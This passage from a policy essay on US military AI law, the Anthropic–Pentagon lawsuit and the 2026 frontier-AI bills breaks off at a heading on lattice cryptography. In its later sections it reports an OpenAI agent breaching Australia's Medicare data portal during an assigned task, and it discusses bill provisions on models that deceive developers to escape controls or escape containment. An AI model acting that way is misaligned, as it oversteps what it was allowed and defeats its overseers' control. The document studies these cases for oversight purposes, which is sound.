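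These checks are similar to the ones Goldman recommended to laypeople choosing between experts, and they have the same weakness. They can show that an official reasoned badly, but a badly reasoned warning may still be true. Lin treated the Pentagon's testing as good enough to catch a tampered model because the government submitted no evidence that it wasn't. That is a fair way to decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish whether the tests would work.

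A court unsure about a security measure can take a middle course, leaving the measure in force but sending it back to the agency for a proper process, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Hesai case. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon would have had to hear the company's reply and explain why ending the contract wasn't enough, while Claude stayed excluded. Lin considered this and decided against it because she had found that the designation violated the statute as well as the required procedure. This course would have given the D.C. Circuit, which was worried about interfering in a war, a cautious way to insist on better reasons.

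### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case decided by the three-judge panel. Anthropic argues that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warns American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

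The argument about unchecked power is Anthropic's best, because it concerns every supplier and doesn't require the judges to decide what Hegseth was thinking. The conflict with Lin's ruling is a weaker reason for a rehearing, since an appeals court doesn't have to follow a trial judge in another part of the country.

The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts reject most requests for a rehearing by the full court.

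The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also put on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The September ruling remains in force. Lawyers at the law firm Blank Rome have advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that did stop entirely would go further than the D.C. Circuit's ruling requires, since the exclusion covers only work for the Pentagon.

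## Congress and the rules for military AI in the 2027 defence bill

Both courts in the Anthropic case had to apply purchasing laws, because Congress had never decided whether the Pentagon may use AI in the two ways the company refused to support. Several members of Congress tried to fill that gap in spring 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance and nuclear launch into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Unless Congress enacts similar rules, the main American rule on autonomous weapons will remain one the Pentagon wrote for itself.

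### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a certain area over the next two hours may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

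Most of the directive is about procedure. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before development starts, and senior officials review it again before troops receive it. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against missiles arriving too fast for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

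In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, complained that the executive branch can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress. No statute contains the directive's testing rule, so the board that Hegseth set up in January could waive it too.

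A statute would also automatically narrow the contracts that allow any lawful use, and officers would have a duty to refuse an order that clearly broke the new law. But courts might do little to enforce it, because the family of someone killed abroad by an autonomous weapon would struggle to sue in the United States. Enforcement would depend mostly on the Pentagon's own lawyers and on Congress's control of the Pentagon's budget.

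So far Congress has mainly asked for information. Since the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 also requires it to report waivers, including a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. According to Lawfare, the section also gives Congress some view of the Pentagon's legal analysis. The waiver reports are useful only while the directive is strict, because if the Pentagon loosened it, officials would need fewer waivers and have less to report.

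### The President's order to revise it

In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days. He also called for "rigorous oversight" but, as Small Wars Journal points out, did not name anyone to carry it out. Ten days later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the updated directive would protect American troops, and argued that it would put more civilians at risk.

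The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or how much any new version differs from the old one. The push for more autonomous weapons continued regardless. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo from early December that set deadlines for organising the command.

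The Senate committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommended a similar command of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The argument between Congress and the Pentagon was about the conditions for using these weapons.

### The bills of spring 2026

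Most of the members who introduced bills were Democrats, and they wrote the bills while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in court. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed three outright bans. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defence spending and defence policy, introduced a bill on 8 June that mostly set conditions, and the Senate committee adopted much of its language.

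| | Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Coons–Reed language in the Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Bans lethal ones "without human involvement" | Allows them if they meet requirements on human judgment, supervision and testing |
| Domestic surveillance | Bans the use of the Pentagon's AI for mass surveillance | Offers less specific protection |
| Nuclear launch | Bans AI for launching or detonating a nuclear weapon | Bans AI for the decision to launch or detonate one |

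The Arms Control Association found the Coons–Reed language less specific about surveillance than proposals from other Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff of California. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York went further than the committee on nuclear weapons with a bill of 2 June that would also have banned using AI to target them. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on a bill that supplied substantial parts of the committee's text.

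Even Senator Slotkin's surveillance ban might leave a large gap. According to her office's summary, the *AI Guardrails Act*, the provision "reinforces" existing protections, including freedom from tracking or monitoring "based solely on" a person's speech, associations or assembly. If the ban used that standard, it might not protect the 300 Americans in the earlier example whose phones had often been near a foreign agent's. The Pentagon would have tracked them because of where they went, using records it had bought legally.

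Accounts differ on which senators deserve credit for the committee's provisions. Senator Slotkin's office announced in June that she had worked to include her AI Guardrails Act in the bill. Small Wars Journal credits an amendment by Kelly, while the Arms Control Association traces the language mainly to Coons and Reed. The association's account is the most convincing, because the association compares the proposals and isn't promoting any senator's record. Its account also fits the surveillance provision better than Slotkin's announcement, which promised that "AI cannot be used to spy on the American people". But the bills overlapped enough that each senator can find some of their own proposals in the result.

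Slotkin and Kelly then voted against the whole bill in committee, which approved it by 18 votes to 9. They objected to its cost of about $1.15 trillion and to the way Trump had gone to war with Iran, so a voter could not tell from their votes where either of them stood on autonomous weapons.

### What the Senate committee's text would require

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to make it more specific. Commanders and operators would need to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. People would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text would also write the directive's existing review process into law.

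An attack early in the war with Iran is a useful test of these rules. A missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, cited in Small Wars Journal, argued that Maven had relied on old information, because the site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. He wrote that "people failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

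If Baker is right, a stop button would not have saved the children, because the people who could have pressed it were relying on the same database. Records of the data behind each target would have helped investigators find the outdated entry. Realistic testing might have caught the problem before the war if testers had planted some outdated entries and counted how many the operators noticed. A requirement that applied only to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, which isn't one under the directive because a person using it orders each strike.

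Records of a model's "logic" will be harder to produce than records of its data. The Pentagon can log the image, the version of the model, its confidence score and what the operator did next, but not a full explanation of the model's output, which even its developers can't give. A commander could then have "ultimate responsibility" for a mistake that began in the model's training. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions "ultimately drive outcomes".

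Slotkin's office lists a provision for an "AI bill of materials", which would require companies to tell the Pentagon what AI components their systems contain. This would give a defence secretary a legal right to some of the information she otherwise has to bargain for, though probably not to error rates.

The committee also wanted a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation regulators have used near-miss reports for decades to find dangers before a crash. A military version could show that the same model had confused the same two kinds of building in three different commands, a pattern no single command would notice. For this to work, operators would have to believe that an honest report wouldn't end their careers. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also included an AI incident reporting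 programme and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The simplest provision, on nuclear weapons, would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. It would change little for the military, because American policy already kept people in charge of that decision. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy went further, promising a human role in every action critical to informing the President's decision as well as carrying it out. Under the Senate text, a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning could still receive an assessment written entirely by a model. The President would still legally make the decision, but would have almost no time to question the advice.

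Kelly's provision would write the review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it. But Pentagon lawyers would still decide in most cases what level of judgment was "appropriate". The text also requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the Pentagon can rewrite. Small Wars Journal's report that the provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum therefore seems too strong.

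### Where the bill stood on 9 December

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and negotiators then combined it with the Senate committee's bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to pass it and the President had to sign it before it could become law.

Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were poor while the bill was being negotiated. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration. *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (The Defense Post, 2026) reports that the text keeps the name "Department of Defense" and omits $350 billion in one-time spending that the administration had requested. The text sets no limits on the war with Iran, though *Congress is putting Iran war and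 counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) describes provisions for overseeing it. On the war, at least, the negotiators were more willing to ask the Pentagon for explanations than to restrict it.

The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and on research and testing, include narrow sections on AI and autonomy. One sets up a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, and another concerns the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels. Neither title has a section whose heading indicates a general rule on autonomous weapons. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's framework in a later title, where Congress often places such rules, as it did with section 1061 of the 2026 act. The June provisions on weapons, surveillance and nuclear launch are therefore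 best treated as a committee's proposals, not as terms of the final bill.

Members will have to vote on the whole package, which also contains a forestry act, a water resources act and the yearly authorisations for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. AI rules in the defence bill have a good chance of passing because Congress passes a defence act every year. But the bill's size makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible for what the rules say, or for leaving them out.

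### Whether Congress can judge technical claims

Legislators who write rules for testing or supervising AI have the same problem as the defence secretary, but less access. They can't run Claude or ChatGPT on classified images themselves, and most have no technical training.

Congress once had its own office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972 and overseen by six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a nearly perfect defence was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office sent it to outside experts and, after they supported it, refused to withdraw it. A member of Congress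 who knew no physics could then see that the Pentagon's claim had failed an independent check.

A new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it cost about $20 million a year. Nothing has fully replaced it. The Congressional Research Service explains technical issues to members, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019 that publishes its own assessments. GAO's auditors found the empty posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division, so Congress can still discover that an office isn't doing its job. But the auditors would need good test data to judge whether a targeting model works, and somebody in the Pentagon has to produce that data.

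That work falls largely to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The Senate committee's text would make this office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments". But the Pentagon had already halved the office's staff, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

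The amount of testing needed depends on how much risk officials will accept. If failures are independent, a tester who sees none needs about 60 trials to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, about 300 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Testers should start again with each new version of a model, which is hard to do within Hegseth's 30-day deadline. Computers can run thousands of image tests overnight, but finding out whether a person would catch the model's mistakes requires much slower trials with tired operators, jammed radios and an opposing team.

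Section 212 of the negotiated bill deals with the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Wider access to those reports would help Congress and the public, but the office would still be short of testers. Section 213 would write the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into law, which should make it harder for a secretary to abolish.

Section 223 would change the advisory role of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government on defence since 1960. In a 2017 report on military uses of AI, JASON warned that deep neural networks were still weak on reliability and accountability. Such advice is valuable because the scientists who give it don't sell AI models or command troops. But JASON depends on the agencies that commission its studies, and in 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract through which it worked. The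 group kept going only because the agency that looks after nuclear warheads stepped in.

The science board and JASON mainly advise the executive, and the 2026 defence act followed the same pattern. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses and to create a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI. This makes some sense because Pentagon staff know the missions, but it leaves Congress relying on the Pentagon to design the assessments, apply them to its own models and report the results. Reviving an independent technology office would cost a tiny fraction of a $1.14 trillion defence budget. The office would also need security clearances and a legal right to see test results.

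Congress also depends on officers being willing to tell it unwelcome things. Slotkin's office says more than 20 generals and admirals have been forced out. The committee's bill would require the administration to explain to Congress in writing why it had removed a senior officer. This wouldn't prevent a president from firing someone for candid testimony, but it would put a reason on record that the officer could dispute.

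### The military's case against detailed limits

Members of Congress could still do harm by legislating on weapons they don't understand. The Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to track and fire at incoming missiles automatically since 1980, because sailors can't react fast enough. A badly drafted ban on lethal weapons "without human involvement" might cover it. Such a ban is hard to word, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

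A requirement for human supervision could also defeat the purpose of some weapons. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have built drones that can finish an attack after losing the link. If American law required an operator to be able to stop every weapon until the moment it struck, an enemy could prevent such drones from legally finishing an attack by jamming their links. Underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact for days, could pose the same problem. Commanders can ask the Pentagon to change a directive during a war, but Congress might take months to amend a statute, and an enemy could read the statute in the meantime.

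These are good reasons to write the law carefully and allow exceptions. They are stronger objections to Slotkin's prohibition than to the committee's text, which accepts autonomous weapons and leaves most technical details to the Pentagon. A law could allow an operator to set limits before launch, such as a small search area and a timer that makes the drone crash harmlessly after 20 minutes. It could also let the secretary waive a rule in an emergency, as long as she told the defence committees, in secret if necessary. The Senate Armed Services Committee writes an NDAA every year, and the 2027 bill is its 66th, so Congress can correct a bad definition the next year.

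The argument for speed also doesn't apply equally to every rule. A jammed drone may have seconds to act, but nobody needs to decide within seconds whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse the movements of millions of Americans. Keeping an incident repository doesn't slow down an attack either.

Congress struck a workable balance on interrogation in 2015, when it made the Army's interrogation manual binding on the CIA as well as the military after years of argument about torture. The secretary can revise the manual, but may not allow the use or threat of force and must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. A similar law for Directive 3000.09 would have given Congress and the public a month to object to whatever the Pentagon wrote in response to the President's June order.

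## AI companies as advisers on laws that would bind them

The defence bill covers what the armed forces may do with AI. Other bills in Congress would govern the companies that build it. Legislators need advice on whether those bills would work, but the companies that know most about how a frontier model might cause a disaster could lose billions of dollars if a law delayed a release, or gain as much if it held back a rival.

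Regulatory capture happens when a body meant to control an industry for the public's benefit serves the industry instead. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture can happen without bribery, because companies often have more at stake in a rule than any single voter does. If a clause is worth a billion dollars to one company and costs each voter three dollars, the company will send lawyers to every meeting about it and most voters will never hear of it. Officials who talk mainly to a company's engineers may also adopt the engineers' view of what is practical, and some officials hope to work for the company later.

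Shutting the companies out is dangerous too, because legislators without technical help can easily write a rule that misses the systems it is meant to cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power for a new official to raise that threshold by rule, but none to lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, that model could fall outside the law until Congress amended it. An engineer at an AI company would probably spot the gap quickly, but might not mention it if her employer stood to benefit.

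### The bills before Congress

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals on frontier AI (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

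The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that it was among several AI bills with no timetable for a vote in September.

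| | Who evaluates a model | Who can block it | On what proof | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (details from the July version) | Private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses and the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the Secretary must justify if the developer objects | The developer, for fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
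| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | No proof of danger; the developer needs approval before release | Not covered in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | A judgment that release would be unacceptably dangerous, with safety standards that the government sets | The developer, for unintended actions its models take against third parties |
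| Sanders–Casar ban | The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Congress, through the ban itself | No proof that a particular model is dangerous, if it has a banned trait | Developers who build a banned system |

The standard of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a new model might help someone make a dangerous virus, but tests have given mixed results. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for the regulator to approve the release, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer go ahead unless the Secretary found the danger imminent.

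The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would have required private verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits against lives is a moral judgment, and the bill would have given it to a firm that the developer hires.

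The SAFE AI Act keeps more of that judgment in government. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft is the only one of the three that addresses how fast AI improves. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that studies and tests advanced AI, limit growth in a model's capabilities or in the resources used to develop it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

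Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, the executive branch is making its own rules. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also write that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A later president could drop both practices without asking Congress.

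### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been offering legislators a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes its main terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check the companies' models and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

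Much of this resembled the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which used a similar definition of catastrophe and also let companies pay their auditors. Both would have overridden state laws on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reports, while leaving child-safety laws alone. The biggest differences were who could work as an evaluator and whether the government could act before going to court.

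Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, let them certify themselves, and did not let the department set standards either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Companies could get overly favourable reports even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing a real danger. A company that has to accept whichever evaluator it is assigned gets a false all-clear 20% of the time. If it can consult five evaluators and hire the most favourable, it gets one about 67% of the time. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would, should keep out the worst of them, but companies could still pick the most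 favourable of those licensed. To prevent that, the department would have to choose the evaluator itself.

The FRONTIER Act's July version let the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft required the department to win its case before it could block anything, and the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The two courts in Anthropic's own case had just disagreed about deference, and Anthropic's draft would have settled the question in the developer's favour for dangerous models.

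Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft directed the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block it. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the department would already have had to show that a very large loss was imminent. Still, the wording could lead an undecided judge to favour the developer. Calvin also objected to a clause preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which he thought would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

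After its designation in March, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Secretary who disliked a company could have suspended its model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, without advance notice if he said the danger was imminent. But a bill can guard against this abuse without making the government wait for a court, by letting an emergency order take effect at once and lapse unless a judge confirms it within a few days.

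The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Within three days of the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

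Legislators could still learn something from the draft by applying Goldman's advice about experts' interests. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI that does AI research. Those rules would restrict Anthropic and raise its expenses, so its support for them is some evidence that it takes the dangers seriously, although they might burden a less careful rival even more. Anthropic's preference for unlicensed evaluators is much weaker evidence that such evaluators would work.

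### What other companies want and what they spend

OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Critics suspected that the company wanted to keep out smaller competitors that couldn't afford the paperwork. They may have been right about the motive, but that didn't show licensing was a bad idea. The MONITOR Act now proposes something similar.

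OpenAI has since published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it. The blueprint relies on CAISI to keep pace with every frontier release and on private assessors to do the assessments. It says developers should remain liable for severe harms, with no general exemption, but states this as a single principle. A company risks little by supporting liability in general until someone specifies who pays for which harms.

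In July more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Their request is more credible than one for lighter rules, because slowing down could reduce the signatories' income and prestige. But it could also benefit companies that are already ahead.

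AI companies and their investors spend money on elections as well as defence lobbying. In 2025 the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues highlight an analysis by Veronica Irwin, who predicts that AI spending on the 2028 election will far exceed what the industry spent on the 2026 midterms. A candidate who angers one group may get help from the other, but neither has much reason to help a candidate who proposes a bill that no AI company could accept, such as the Sanders–Casar ban.

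### What officials know because a company told them

Trump administration officials spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, until Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after that. The announcement was useful to the public, but it also showed how much the government's view of the danger depended on what one company decided to publish. If Anthropic had used Mythos only internally and said nothing, officials might have continued to dismiss the concerns.

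In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September, so for about three months the officials responsible for the portal couldn't assess the effects themselves. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

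The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would have given a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with a fine of up to $1 million for each day of delay. An 80-day delay could therefore cost $80 million, which is 1.6% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the bill's minimum for a "very large" company.

Even so, the bill might not have helped Australia. The report would have gone confidentially to a US official and to any state attorneys general who had asked for such reports, with no requirement to tell the victim. The 72-hour period would have started only when the developer had good reason to believe a critical incident had happened. "Loss of control" counted as a critical incident, but a company could argue that an agent that broke into a website while doing its assigned task was still under control.

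Small changes in such definitions decide which incidents officials hear about, and therefore which ones legislators can respond to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft of the bill left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, although state laws covered them. The July version put some of them back. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

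### Anthropic's decision to delay a model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

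When to train an advanced model is a public-safety decision if the model could cause mass deaths, and Amodei made this one without needing anyone's permission. He explained it publicly, but no voter, legislature or court could overrule his judgment that six weeks was enough.

The delay may not have made the public much safer either. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect that small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors didn't have to stop.

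A company shouldn't need permission to pause, since waiting for permission would defeat the purpose. The government has a much stronger reason to review the decision to resume, because resuming exposes other people to the risk. To make the pause accountable, Anthropic would have to tell a regulator, before it knew any test results, what it feared and which results would justify restarting. Government testers would then check the results themselves. The regulator would need the power to extend the pause and to apply the same conditions to rivals. Otherwise the most careful company could lose ground while another created the same danger almost as soon. Courts would be able to review the regulator's orders, and Congress would receive its reasons.

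The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI set limits on capability growth. The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. Tracking would give officials evidence for deciding how fast AI development should go, but they would need another law to enforce that decision. The best objection to giving CAISI the stronger power is that it could stop useful work for years because of a bad forecast, and that political appointees might use it against companies they dislike. Giving each order a fixed expiry date would help, as long as renewal required new evidence.

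### Ways to depend less on the companies

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Congress could meet both demands and still leave officials dependent on company data, depending on how it arranges the testing.

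Putting government evaluators inside the companies would give officials the best view, because the evaluators could test a model before its developer started using it. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry while there are only about five frontier companies. But evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day, and could earn far more by joining them, may start to think like them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with inspectors based at power plants, and limits how long each can stay at one site. CAISI could also rotate its evaluators if it had enough of them, but the Pentagon's shortage of testers shows that passing a law doesn't guarantee enough staff.

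Independent verifiers would spread the work and keep the government out of company offices. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. But verifiers compete for business from the companies they check. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required GAO to report each year on how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry, which would reveal this conflict of interest without preventing it. Having the regulator assign verifiers and collect the fees would work better. Companies could fairly object that an assigned firm might lack the right expertise or leak their secrets.

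Mandatory incident reports are cheaper than either, and they would be most valuable for incidents that companies would rather keep quiet. But a company that fears a fine for what it finds may look less carefully. The law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and waiving some penalties for prompt, complete reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also let members of the public report incidents, so the victim of a breach wouldn't have to rely on the developer to report it. Voters would have learned little, though, because the official's yearly report would have contained only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

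Congress could also require members to publish any draft bill they receive from a company. Federal lobbyists already disclose how much they spend and which bills they work on, but not the text they propose. After Anthropic's draft leaked, outside lawyers found serious faults in it within days, and the company promised changes. Legislators without technical staff would have had almost no other way to get so much free advice.

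The objection to disclosure is that companies have a constitutional right to petition the government, and that publicity could make their advice less candid. Their lobbyists could also avoid the rule by making suggestions by phone. A narrower rule would apply only when a member introduces a bill containing language from an interested company, and would require the member to say which clauses the company wrote. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer were already fairly open about the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline in November, asked for criticism and released the draft text two weeks later.

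## The cryptography findings of November 2026

Legislators usually can't check what AI companies tell them about dangerous models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a security finding that outsiders could check, in four papers on the mathematics meant to protect communications from future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. Two days later, US officials warned of other weaknesses that AI companies had discovered, but the officials gave almost no details.

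### What lattice cryptography protects

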